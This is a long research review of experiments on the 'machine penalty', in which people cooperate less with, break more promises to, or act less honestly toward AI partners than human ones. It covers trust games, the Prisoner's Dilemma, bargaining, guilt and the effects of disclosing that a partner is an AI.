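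They measured each difference in standard deviations, using a statistic called Hedges' g. A value of −0.5 means the average response to agents was half a standard deviation lower than the average response to people. By convention, researchers call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Response | Studies | Pooled difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | 9 | −0.648 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
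| Moral engagement | 8 | −0.376 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Strategic economic behaviour | 13 | −0.086 | −0.18 to 0.01 |
| Behavioural trust | 18 | −0.020 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Self-disclosure | 9 | 0.025 | −0.16 to 0.21 |

People showed clearly less prosocial behaviour and moral engagement toward agents than toward humans. Prosocial behaviour means voluntarily doing something that benefits the partner, such as sharing money in a dictator game, where one player divides the money and the other has no say. Moral engagement covers moral acts, moral intentions and feelings of guilt. Behavioural trust, which means taking a risk that depends on the partner, was about the same toward both, in line with the behaviour of first players in the Trust game. Self-disclosure was also about the same, which fits the mixed results from studies of what people tell chatbots.

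The pooled difference for strategic economic behaviour is harder to reconcile with algorithm exploitation, because it is less than a tenth of a standard deviation and may be zero. This category covers choices in games where the result depends on what both players do, so the Prisoner's Dilemma seems to belong in it. Karpus and colleagues found a 13-point gap in that game, equivalent to roughly −0.3 on this scale, and a gap in the Trust game equivalent to about −1.0.

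People may treat machines worse mainly when they don't have to guess what their partner will do. The second player in a Trust game is in much the same position as the dictator in a Dictator game, who simply chooses whether to share. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player may defect out of greed or out of fear that the partner will defect. That fear would also lower cooperation with people, which would narrow the gap between how players treat people and machines. This explanation fits both the pooled results and the difference between the two games, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it.

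The evidence for equal treatment is also stronger for behavioural trust than for strategic economic behaviour. In their Bayesian analysis, the data on trust were about 13 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. For strategic economic behaviour the ratio was only about four, so a small machine penalty remains possible.

These averages describe people's reactions to older machines. The studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, and most of the agents followed fixed rules, used traditional machine learning, or had a hidden person controlling them. Zhou and colleagues found some studies of generative AI, but none met their criteria. Most studies involved a single meeting in a laboratory or online.

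### Selfish, cooperative and fair agents

Unlike these earlier agents, language models can negotiate with people in ordinary language. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked whether this removes the machine penalty. In their study, 1,152 students in three Chinese cities each played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma for money, knowing they would face a new partner in every round. The two players sent each other two messages before choosing whether to cooperate.

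Some students played with other students, and the rest played with agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers gave each agent one of three characters. Selfish agents cared only about their own points. Cooperative agents tried to help both players. Fair agents balanced their own interest against the common interest, slightly favoring their own. The researchers never instructed an agent to cooperate or defect, or to keep or break its promises.

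People cooperated about as much with fair agents as with human partners. The difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation and not significant, though with 144 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a slightly lower rate of cooperation with fair agents. Compared with human partners, people cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents and about one standard deviation less with selfish agents.

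It makes sense to defect against a selfish agent. More surprisingly, participants broke promises to cooperative agents more often than to fair agents, even though the cooperative agents cooperated almost all the time and consistently kept their promises, while the fair agents sometimes broke theirs. Participants' guesses about how much other people had cooperated with the cooperative agents fell into two groups. Some thought that most people would return the cooperation, and others thought that most would exploit it.

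Participants still broke more promises to the fair agents than to other people. The gap was modest, about the size of the gap between 20 and 30 per cent. But participants also agreed to cooperate with fair agents more often, which may have made up for the extra broken promises and kept overall cooperation about the same.

People broke their promises to the fair agents even though, in a survey after the game, they rated these agents about one standard deviation higher than human partners on each of trustworthiness, likeability and fairness. As in the Trust game, people expected the machine to behave well but were less careful to behave well in return.

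Wang and colleagues suggest that fair agents succeed because they behave like people, who cooperate but stop when others don't. They also report that people cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises, and less with agents that broke none or many. This doesn't mean that breaking a promise makes an agent more effective, because the analysis combined all three kinds of agent. The pattern may simply reflect that fair agents broke a few promises and did well, possibly for other reasons.

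The experiment also mixes the effect of being a machine with the effect of cooperating reliably, because it compares cooperative agents with ordinary students. The agents cooperated far more reliably than any group of students would, and people might exploit a human who always cooperates too. Karpus and colleagues avoided this problem by using an AI that cooperated as often as people did.

A second version of the experiment helps separate the two. The researchers told these participants only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans", and the main results did not change. If people cooperated less with cooperative agents without being told which they faced, the agents' behaviour probably mattered more than the label. The evidence is not conclusive, because participants may have guessed from the messages that their partner was a machine.

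### One conversation with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos's repeated game gives the most favourable picture of how people treat an AI partner. Each participant played seven games, changing partners after each game but not between rounds. Without chat, participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 per cent of rounds. A single conversation before the first round raised this to 84 per cent, and talking before every round raised it only slightly more, to 85 per cent.

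Participants seemed to exploit GPT-5.2 in the games without chat, but no group played against a person without chat, so participants might have treated a person just as badly. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of almost every game, while participants did so in only 50 to 65 per cent, depending on the game. Cooperation broke down in 64 per cent of games, and the participant defected first in nearly all of those. In a similar experiment between humans, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) found only 26 per cent cooperation without chat. Their game was riskier because one in ten choices registered wrongly, so the figures are not directly comparable.

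There was no sign of a machine penalty when participants could chat. Those who talked before every round cooperated in 85 per cent of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 76 per cent with a person. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051) and shrank to three percentage points in the last three games.

The AI and human conditions differed in more than the type of partner. Participants had 120 seconds to chat with the AI and 40 seconds with a person, partly because the AI needed time to respond. The researchers ran both AI conditions with chat in Lancaster, and the human condition and the condition without chat in Birmingham. A difference between student groups is unlikely to account for a 35-point rise after one conversation, but it could account for some of the nine-point gap between partners.

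People may have cooperated mainly because they expected GPT-5.2 to retaliate if they didn't. In 96 per cent of the conversations before a game, its messages included a threat to punish defection. In the games without chat, it retaliated almost every time, for 2.4 rounds on average. A participant who had read such a threat had a selfish reason to cooperate, and Karpus and colleagues had already found that people cooperate with an AI when doing so benefits them. High cooperation after a conversation therefore doesn't prove that people felt any obligation to the AI.

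Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people used when they could talk before every round. Against a person, the most common was tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move (40 per cent). Against the AI, none of the participants seemed to use tit-for-tat, and 40 per cent seemed to cooperate unconditionally. These estimates are uncertain because the two strategies look identical until somebody defects, and only about one round in six against the AI came after a defection. In an earlier version of the paper, Anwar and Georgalos concluded that people cooperate with AI through conditional rules and do not come to trust it as they trust each other. The October 2026 version gives almost the opposite interpretation.

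### Why the two experiments disagree about promises

Wang and colleagues found that people often break promises to AI agents. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people almost always keep their promises to cooperate, even those they make to a machine. The two studies examined different people's promises under different incentives, so their conclusions may be compatible.

The figure of 94 to 98 per cent in Anwar and Georgalos is for conditional promises, such as "I'll cooperate as long as you do", and GPT-5.2 made nearly all of them. In games with a single conversation beforehand, the AI made about 418 of the 441 conditional promises and participants made about 23. In games where players could talk before every round, the AI made about 510 of 520.

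When people could talk to the AI before every round, they stated a rule for their own play only 26 times and followed it 22 times. The researchers warn that these numbers are too small to support conclusions. Participants made commitments of any kind in 27 per cent of their turns to write to the AI, compared with 45 per cent when the partner was a person. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, had experts read all the messages and counted how often participants agreed to cooperate and then defected.

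The incentives differed even more. In the Chinese experiment, people never knowingly met the same partner twice, so breaking a promise earned extra points and brought no later penalty. In the British one, the partner stayed for the whole game and could retaliate. If the partner responded to a broken promise by defecting for the rest of the game, a person who broke one at the start would on average lose more than they gained, so even a selfish person would keep it.

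The evidence about human promises therefore comes almost entirely from Wang and colleagues, and it suggests that people keep promises less reliably when the partner is an AI and they don't expect to deal with it again. A supplier who negotiates once with a retailer's purchasing bot is roughly in that position. An employee who works with the same AI assistant every day is closer to the British participants, as long as the assistant remembers past interactions and responds to them. If it forgets each conversation, the employee may have as little to lose as the supplier.

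A better test would combine the two designs. Researchers could let people talk to the same language model, vary whether they would meet it again, and count only the promises that people made. The test would also need human partners in every condition.

### One AI among several people

In all of these experiments, people faced one partner at a time. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, studied groups of four, each with three people and a simple computer program. They told some groups that the fourth member was a person and others that it was an AI. The final sample was 236 people.

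In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens and decided how many to put in a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four members. Each token in the pot returned 0.375 tokens to every member, including the person who contributed it. Keeping a token always earned the individual more, but the group would earn the most if all four members contributed everything.

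The label made almost no difference to average contributions, which differed by 0.4 tokens. The researchers could rule out a difference of more than five tokens in either direction. But they had not planned this test in advance, and five tokens is about an eighth of the typical contribution of around 40, so a modest effect could still exist. People's contributions depended more on what they and the others in their group had given in the previous round. If the others had given ten tokens more, a participant gave about 1.4 tokens more.

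Mutzner and colleagues call this pattern "normative equivalence", meaning that people followed the same norms of cooperation whether or not one member was an AI. They call it "bounded" because participants saw only the group's total, not individual contributions, and so could not tell whether the AI was generous. The program contributed everything in some groups and nothing in others, but this did not significantly change how much people gave. Since people hardly reacted to what the fourth member did, it is not surprising that they didn't react to its label.

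The game also gave people no way to exploit the AI alone. A participant who kept all 100 tokens deprived the AI and two other people of 37.5 tokens each. Anyone reluctant to cheat those two people had to cooperate with the AI as well. This could explain why Makovi and colleagues (2025) did find a machine penalty in groups whose members believed all their partners were machines. In those groups, a selfish choice appeared to take nothing from other people.

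## Why do people treat machines differently?

People may treat machines worse than people because it costs them less to do so. In a simple model of this idea, a person lies or defects when:

gain > guilt + damage to image + concern for the victim + expected punishment

The model assumes that people weigh the money they could gain from dishonesty against four deterrents. Guilt is how bad they expect to feel afterwards, damage to image is how much they mind what others will think of them, and concern for the victim is how much they mind someone else losing out. Expected punishment is the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. The model expresses each deterrent as the amount of money that would compensate for it. Under most explanations of the machine penalty, machines weaken one of these deterrents.

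In the Trust game that Karpus, Krüger and colleagues reported in 2021, a second player who took everything earned 60 cents more than one who shared, and the game ended before anyone could punish them. Since 75 per cent shared with a person, most players must have had other reasons to share that outweighed the 60 cents. Only 34 per cent shared with an AI, so for about four players in ten, facing an AI seems to have weakened those reasons enough for the money to outweigh them, though the game doesn't show which reasons weakened.

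The reasons people avoid dishonesty can also overlap. If someone feels guilty because they harmed a person, guilt and concern for the victim are partly the same thing.

### Guilt

*People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) states one explanation in its title. *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies the same explanation to customers. Across four studies, people were more inclined to behave unethically toward an AI or a robot than toward a human employee, and they expected to feel less guilty about it. Giving the machine human-like features reduced the unethical behaviour. Kim and colleagues also tested whether people behaved this way because they saw the machine as less warm, less competent or less able to catch them, but none of these explained the effect.

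Science Says, a publisher of research summaries, describes what appear to be the same experiments. It reports that people were 34.7 per cent more likely to act unethically with an AI and felt 19.5 per cent less guilty. The first figure is hard to interpret without a starting rate, since it could mean a rise from 10 to 13 per cent or from 50 to 67 per cent.

Giroux, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, asked 128 people to imagine that either a waitress or an AI system had given them a restaurant bill with a mistake in their favour. Participants rated whether they would take advantage of the mistake on a scale from 1 (definitely would) to 7 (definitely would not), and the average was 5.00 with the waitress and 4.12 with the AI. They then rated how guilty they would feel about keeping quiet, which averaged 5.50 with the waitress and 4.70 with the AI.

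The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in honesty guilt might explain. They multiplied the effect of the AI on guilt by the strength of the link between guilt and honesty, which gave an indirect effect of −0.35 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.66 to −0.05). The remaining direct effect was −0.09 and could easily be zero. Guilt therefore accounted, statistically, for about four fifths of the gap (0.35/0.44).

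The difference in guilt ratings does not prove that lower guilt made people less honest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the waitress or the AI, so the type of partner probably caused that difference. But they did not vary guilt separately, and participants rated their guilt after saying what they would do. Someone who had just said they would report the mistake may have given a high guilt rating to be consistent. Scrupulous people may also score high on both questions even if guilt isn't what makes them honest. A stronger test would change only how guilty people feel and measure whether they become more honest.

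In a second study, 303 people imagined that a shop had charged them $1.69 for an item priced at $16.90. On average, they rated their intention to report the error at 5.60 out of 7 with a human cashier, 5.03 with an AI checkout and 4.48 with an ordinary self-checkout machine. Guilt again helped explain the gap between the human and each machine. It did not clearly explain the gap between the two machines, because guilt hardly differed between them (5.10 and 4.83, p = 0.19). Something else may make people more honest with an AI than with a simpler machine, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference in guilt.

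A final study asked 147 people how human-like they thought AI was in general. Those who saw it as more human-like were more willing to report an error to an AI checkout and expected to feel guiltier if they didn't. But how human-like they considered AI accounted for only 4.5 per cent of the variation in willingness. People who see AI as human-like may also differ in other ways that make them more honest.

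All of these customers were imaginary. People in the Reciprocity game made choices about real money, but they too rated their guilt after choosing.

### Who loses the money?

The restaurant in the first scenario loses the same amount whether a waitress or an AI prepares the bill. If people cared only about the restaurant's loss, they would have felt equally guilty in both cases. Perhaps they imagined the waitress would get into trouble or have to make up the difference. In most games against a computer, by contrast, nobody seems to lose anything.

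In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) tested how much it matters who receives a machine's earnings. They recruited 1,198 people in the United States, 899 of whom made decisions for real money. Each decision-maker chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of which paid the chooser more, and the researchers paid out one choice at random. Some played a dictator game, and others played a game in which the partner moved first and could hand them the decision. The partner was either a person or a machine, and the researchers varied what they told participants about who would receive the machine's earnings.

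| Who received the partner's earnings | Unselfish choices |
|---|---|
| The partner, who was a person | 29.9% |
| Another participant, through a machine | 24.3% |
| The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| Participants received no information | 14.5% |
| The machine itself | 13.4% |
| Nobody | 9.4% |

People were much more generous to a machine when a person would receive its money, but still less generous than they were to a person directly. Having a machine in between accounted for about six percentage points of the gap in generosity between people and machines. The lack of a human beneficiary accounted for another 10 to 15 points, or 60 to 73 per cent of the gap in this experiment, depending on whether the machine "kept" the money or nobody did.

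The researchers also estimated how much people cared about their partner's earnings when they were ahead. Leaving aside reciprocity, the model for this case is:

value of an outcome = (1 − β) × own money + β × partner's money

A person with weight β would give up β/(1 − β) pounds for the partner to receive one more pound. With a human partner, β was 0.35, so people would give up a little over 50p. When the partner was a machine and a person received its money, β was about 0.25, so they would give up just over 30p. When no person received the money, or participants didn't know who did, β was close to zero.

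When participants had less than their partner, they gave almost no weight to the partner's money, whether the partner was a person or a machine. *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines* (de Melo and Gratch, 2015) describes a similar asymmetry, in which people dislike having less than a machine but don't seem to mind having more.

Some of the machine penalty may be reasonable. If nobody receives the machine's share, a participant who gives up money for the machine only saves the researchers money. Von Schenk and colleagues classify 55 per cent of people in that situation as "spiteful", compared with 11 per cent of those with a human partner. The label is misleading because those who chose the larger amount took no money from another participant.

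It is also unclear whether people see the machine itself as a victim. In an earlier survey that von Schenk and colleagues cite, 299 people rated whether machines need or desire money, and the average was 26 out of 100, compared with 83 for humans. Lee, Lucas and Gratch had participants negotiate with machines that appeared to have more or less of a mind. Afterward, participants gave moral standing only to the machines they perceived as able to feel.

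### Convenient beliefs

Of the 160 studies that von Schenk and colleagues reviewed, 132 did not tell participants where the machine's money would go. In their own experiment, people who weren't told behaved much like people who knew that the machine kept the money.

Afterwards, 42 per cent of these uninformed participants said they believed nobody received the money. The researchers then showed the same instructions to 150 new people, who made no decisions and so had no reason to justify themselves. Only 18 per cent of this new group gave that answer. They were also more likely to guess that the experimenters kept it (21 per cent, against 4 per cent).

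Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people chose the belief that made selfishness easier to justify. That seems likely, but the difference between the two groups could have other causes. The researchers recruited the groups separately, and 55 per cent of the first were women, compared with 36 per cent of the second. Playing 30 rounds could also have changed what people thought about the money for reasons unrelated to justifying selfishness.

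If the conclusion is right, people partly control how much they care about the victim. A customer who makes an inflated claim through an insurer's chatbot could tell themselves that no one pays, even though the insurer does and may pass the cost on to other customers.

Knowing that a machine has a human beneficiary doesn't always stop people from exploiting it. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues still saw about as much exploitation in the Trust game when the AI's earnings were to go to an institution. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found exploitation in repeated games even though the artificial agent acted for a person.

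These results may differ from those of von Schenk and colleagues mainly in degree, because people in that experiment also gave less when a machine stood between them and the person. An institution may also seem less like a victim than another participant, but that can't explain the behaviour in the repeated games, where a person stood behind the agent. This explanation also fits poorly with the table, where the results were almost the same whether the money went to an ordinary participant or to the programmer, one of the researchers, who kept it for the research budget.

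### What others might think

People may care less about looking dishonest to a machine than to another person, which would explain why the extra cheating in Zurich consisted mostly of large, suspicious claims. If people only felt less guilty about lying to a machine, small lies might have become more common too. The evidence is not conclusive, because some students may have moved from small lies to large ones while others moved from honesty to small lies.

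People seem to care less about a chatbot's opinion than a person's when they buy something embarrassing. Roddel (2025) describes research led by Jianna Jin at the University of Notre Dame, in which shoppers preferred a chatbot to a person when buying products such as diarrhoea medicine or acne cream, even when shopping alone at home. The shoppers had no reason to lie, so the research supports only the first step of the argument, that machines make people less self-conscious.

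Concern about image is a weaker explanation for how people behaved in the games, because players were anonymous and the researchers could see every choice whether the partner was a person or a machine. A player might still dislike a stranger being annoyed with them, but the damage to their reputation would be slight.

Von Schenk and colleagues report that 3 to 5 per cent of participants paid to benefit a machine even when no person received the money and the total did not grow. They suggest that these participants were confused or wanted to look good to the experimenter. If some wanted to look good, then image matters a little even in an anonymous game, though the audience is the experimenter rather than the machine.

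### Punishment and reward

The customer studies give little support to another possible explanation, that people expect machines to be worse at catching or punishing them. Giroux and colleagues found no significant difference in how likely people thought the shop was to detect the billing error, and Kim and colleagues ruled out a similar explanation. In the single Trust game, the gap was large even though nobody could retaliate.

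*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when players can respond to each other. Nearly 2,000 people, in groups of four, played 20 rounds of a shared-pot game much like the one in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment.

Every player was human, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines. Any difference in contributions between the two groups therefore had to come from what participants believed about their partners, not from how machines play.

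| What players could do | How much less they gave to supposed machines, in tokens (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See what each player gave | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Also reward other players | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Also punish other players | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Also reward and punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Punishment alone raised contributions but did not remove the gap. This suggests that expecting to get away with it is not the only reason people exploit machines. With both tools available, the data no longer showed clear evidence of a gap, although they were still consistent with a difference of two tokens.

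Part of the change also came from people treating humans slightly worse. Players with both tools gave 1.8 tokens more to supposed machines and about one token less to humans than groups with only one of the tools. The drop for humans makes up over a third of the apparent improvement, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17).

Makovi and colleagues suggest that people test machines to see how little they can get away with giving. When players could reward but not punish, those who had received two or three rewards from partners they believed were machines tended to give less in the next round. Players who believed their partners were human kept their contributions steady. The drop disappeared when players could also punish, even though they rarely did. Makovi and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test.

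They also found no machine penalty when they told participants that their group contained only one or two machines, in which case selfishness would have hurt other people too.

### Servants and partners

How willing people are to be dishonest with a machine may depend on the role they think it has. In *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters*, customers behaved less ethically toward an AI servant than toward an AI partner. The proposed explanation is moral disengagement, which means finding reasons why the usual moral rules do not apply. For example, a customer might think that a servant is there to give them what they want.

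The difference between the servant and partner roles was smaller when the AI was human-like, when other people could easily see the customer's behaviour, and when being moral was an important part of the customer's identity. The effect of visibility suggests that image matters as well as moral reasoning. But most of the evidence comes from imagined situations, so it is uncertain how much changing the AI's role would affect what customers actually do.

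Giroux and colleagues suggest that people see dealings with an AI as an exchange in which each side gets what it can, while they see dealings with a person as involving some care for the other's welfare. If so, keeping quiet about a mistake would break a norm when dealing with a waitress but not with an AI. They did not measure how participants saw these relationships, so this remains a hypothesis.

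### Japan and the United States

If people everywhere cared less about machines by nature, the machine penalty should appear in every country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) recruited 600 people in Japan to play the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. They translated the earlier American instructions, offered similar pay, and compared the results with those of 604 Americans from the 2021 study.

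| Game and country | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Trust, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that Japanese participants would also exploit the AI, though perhaps less than Americans did. In both games, they found no significant difference in how Japanese participants treated humans and AIs.

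This doesn't prove that the gap is absent in Japan. Among second players in the Trust game and players in the Prisoner's Dilemma who expected cooperation, 69 per cent of Japanese participants cooperated with a person and 61 per cent with an AI. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of that size. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, though this is clear only in the Trust game (p = 0.006). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

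Still, the Trust result is hard to explain as a fixed human response to machines. Second players in Japan and the United States faced the same decision and were given the same description of the AI, but more of those in Japan cooperated when the AI did. Greater faith in AI does not explain the difference, because only 70 per cent of second players in Japan expected the AI to cooperate, compared with 83 per cent in the United States.

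Guilt followed a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who exploited a cooperative partner rated their guilt at 1.5 on average if the partner was a person and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese participants felt about equally guilty in both cases, averaging 2.5 for an AI. Only participants who exploited their partner gave this rating, and more of the Japanese participants had cooperated. If guilt kept the most guilt-prone people from exploiting the AI, these figures would understate the difference between the countries. But the difference in guilt may not have caused the difference in behavior, since something else may have caused both.

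Karpus and colleagues cite earlier research in which Japanese people were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel emotions. They also suggest that Japanese participants may worry more about their reputation, or may be more likely to imagine a person who benefits from the AI's earnings. The AI's points benefited nobody in either country, so the lack of a human beneficiary can't by itself explain why Americans shared so much less with it.

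The results do not show a simple difference between East and West either. Karpus and colleagues cite a study in which people in China considered it more acceptable to mistreat automated vehicles than vehicles with human drivers, and the Chinese students in Wang and colleagues' experiment broke more promises to AI agents than to people. Japan and the United States also differ in language, economic conditions and much else, so "culture" may be too simple an explanation.

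### Different causes for lying and exploitation

The best evidence about selfish choices concerns who is harmed. When von Schenk and colleagues changed who received the money, people's real choices changed. The evidence for guilt is weaker because it comes mostly from hypothetical customer scenarios and from ratings people gave after deciding. People's stated intentions toward machines don't always match what they do when money is at stake.

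Feeling less guilty could still be why people find it easier to take the money when they think nobody loses. Von Schenk and colleagues measured people's choices but not their guilt, so their results can't show whether this is the reason.

However, a missing victim cannot explain the coin-toss results, because the Zurich researchers paid for every false claim whether a student made it to a person or to a form. The two conditions differed in whether someone was there to hear the lie, so concern about image, or discomfort at lying directly to another person, better explains the gap. A missing victim is the better explanation in the anonymous games, where players had little reputation to protect but replacing the human partner with a machine often removed the beneficiary.

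A company that wants customers to treat its chatbot more fairly might therefore tell them which person loses when they take advantage of it. The same message may do less to stop false claims if customers already know who is paying, as the students in Zurich did.

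## Does disclosing that a partner is an AI change behaviour?

Disclosing that a partner is an AI usually makes people less cooperative at first. In experiments that isolate this effect, it is moderate, at about ten percentage points in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and about 18 per cent of a player's earnings in group bargaining. The effect doesn't always appear. Wang and colleagues found no significant machine penalty toward fair agents, and Anwar and Georgalos found none when people could chat, although participants in both experiments knew they faced an AI. When people can choose between partners and see the results, disclosure can help AI partners that treat them well.

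### Changing only the label

People also respond to how a partner behaves, so researchers measuring the effect of disclosure have to keep that behaviour the same and change only what people believe about the partner.

One way to test whether disclosure changes behaviour is to tell some participants that a bot is a person, or that a person is a bot. Makovi and colleagues, for example, described human players as machines. Researchers can avoid this deception by asking each participant for two decisions, one in case the partner turns out to be a person and one in case it turns out to be an AI. But putting the two questions side by side may encourage people to answer them differently.

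### A bot that could pass as human

In 2018 Google presented Duplex, a voice assistant that phoned businesses to make bookings and could pass as human. Critics called it deceitful and wanted such systems to identify themselves as AI. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, tested whether such disclosure reduces cooperation. They had 698 people in the United States and Canada play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a single partner. Half played with a person and half with a bot. In each group, the researchers told some participants the truth about whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told others the opposite.

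The bot ran S++, an algorithm that learns during the game. It rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. Overall, people cooperated 46 per cent of the time with bots and 41 per cent with other people. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. If that figure holds for the games with real bots, people cooperated with bots roughly 51 per cent of the time when they thought the bot was a person and 41 per cent when they knew it was a bot.

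The bot therefore did better than a human partner only when people didn't know it was a bot. People initially cooperated less with a partner they knew was a bot than with one they knew was human. Cooperation ended up at about the same level in both cases, but only because it had declined between people.

The label made no significant difference to people's first choice, but it made a significant difference from the second round on, whether or not the partner had cooperated. In the statistical model for the second round, believing that the partner was human had about half as much influence as seeing the partner cooperate in the first round.

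Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also looked for a way to disclose without losing cooperation. They told another 190 people that their partner was a bot, and added one sentence saying that people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human. These participants behaved much like those who knew about the bot but received no advice. A demonstration or a more detailed explanation might work better.

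The bot's algorithm, S++, stayed the same throughout the experiment, but its moves depended on how people played. When people defected, S++ lowered its target payoff, which made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The target fell further when people knew they were playing a bot. A small difference in how people first treated the bot could therefore have grown as the bot responded, so some of the ten-point gap may be an indirect effect of the label.

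### People labelled as AI

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) analysed bargaining among 2,234 people in the United States, in groups of three. Each player saw the other two labelled as "Human" or "AI", but people made every decision, which avoided the complications of a learning algorithm. Players did not know their own label, so they couldn't adjust their behaviour to fit it.

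In each round, three players had two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two of them could settle the division by agreeing on it for ten seconds, even if it left the third with nothing. The value of a point fell steadily from 25.5p at the start of the round to zero. Groups played ten rounds with the same members and labels, and each player's bonus came from one round chosen at random.

In groups that contained both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less:

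| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | 87.9p | 72.5p |
| Included in the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when included | 99.6p | 87.3p |

Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71 per cent of the earnings gap to worse terms and 29 per cent to exclusion from agreements. Players labelled AI would have earned about 77p per round if they had joined agreements as often as the others but on their own terms (0.882 × 87.3p), and about 83p if they had received the others' terms but joined as rarely as they did (0.835 × 99.6p). Even when all three players accepted the division, those labelled AI earned about 12p less.

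The bias was already present in opening offers. Players who faced one opponent of each label offered about 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to 2.6 to the one labelled AI.

There is better evidence that players favoured one opponent over the other than that they kept more for themselves when dealing with a supposed AI. In two-player agreements, they kept an average of 5.37 points with a partner labelled AI and 5.26 with one labelled human. The difference was significant in the one-sided test the researchers had planned (p = 0.044), but not in a two-sided test (p = 0.089). Neither test was significant when the researchers measured money instead of points. The comparison also leaves out any offers too mean to be accepted, because it includes only the deals that players reached.

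The labels mostly affected how the money was divided and had little effect on the total. Players averaged 80.5p in groups where everyone was labelled human and 76.8p in groups where everyone was labelled AI. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, less cooperation leaves the two players with less in total.

To test whether participants were kinder to an AI that acted for someone, the researchers told some groups that AI players were independent agents, and told others that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was 16.0p with independent agents and 14.8p with possible delegates, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the test could not quite rule out a change of 7p, almost half of the gap, so delegation might still matter.

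This result seems to conflict with that of von Schenk and colleagues, who found that people were much more generous to a machine when a person received its money. Bargaining may be different because a low offer can be a tactic. Someone who expects an AI to accept any profitable deal has a reason to offer it less, whoever it represents. Godazgar and colleagues could not tell whether players made low offers for this reason or because they thought an AI deserved less.

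Only 9 per cent of participants said they had doubted that their supposed AI opponents were really AIs. But the researchers excluded people who could not recall their opponents' labels after the game. Real users often ignore labels, so a notice on a website may have a smaller average effect.

### When people only suspect an AI

People online often suspect that they are dealing with an AI but can't be sure. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, compared knowing that an AI is involved with being unsure. In their main experiment, 2,905 people in Britain made decisions in five games. Sometimes a January 2023 version of ChatGPT decided for the other participant, who still received the money.

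About two thirds of participants made separate decisions for a human partner and for ChatGPT. The rest made only one decision, because they knew that their partner could have handed the decision to ChatGPT but didn't know whether the partner had done so. One of the games was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing.

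| Decision | Human decides for partner | ChatGPT decides for partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Returned to a trusting partner, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Offered in the Ultimatum Game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, but they don't all reflect ill will. Participants who trusted ChatGPT less were protecting their own money, and they were right to be wary, since ChatGPT often trusted others but returned little when others trusted it. In another game, both players earned more if they named the same planet. Participants chose the most popular planet 69 per cent of the time with a person but 60 per cent with ChatGPT, probably because they found ChatGPT's choice harder to guess.

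The amount that people returned after being trusted is better evidence of exploitation, and it fell by only about 8 per cent. In the Trust game of Karpus and colleagues, the share of people who returned the favour fell by more than half. One likely reason for the difference is that ChatGPT's earnings went to another participant, whereas in the earlier game nobody received the AI's points.

People who were unsure about their partner behaved as if they faced a human. Dvorak and colleagues' index of how much all the decisions benefited the players was 0.69 for a known human partner, 0.65 for a known AI and 0.71 for an unknown partner. Participants delegated about 41 per cent of decisions to an AI when they could do so secretly, and most expected others to delegate too. If people had reacted in proportion to the chance that their partner had delegated, the index would have fallen to about 0.67.

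The design may explain part of this result. People who made separate decisions for a human and an AI were in effect asked whether the difference mattered to them, while those who made a single decision may have thought less about the AI.

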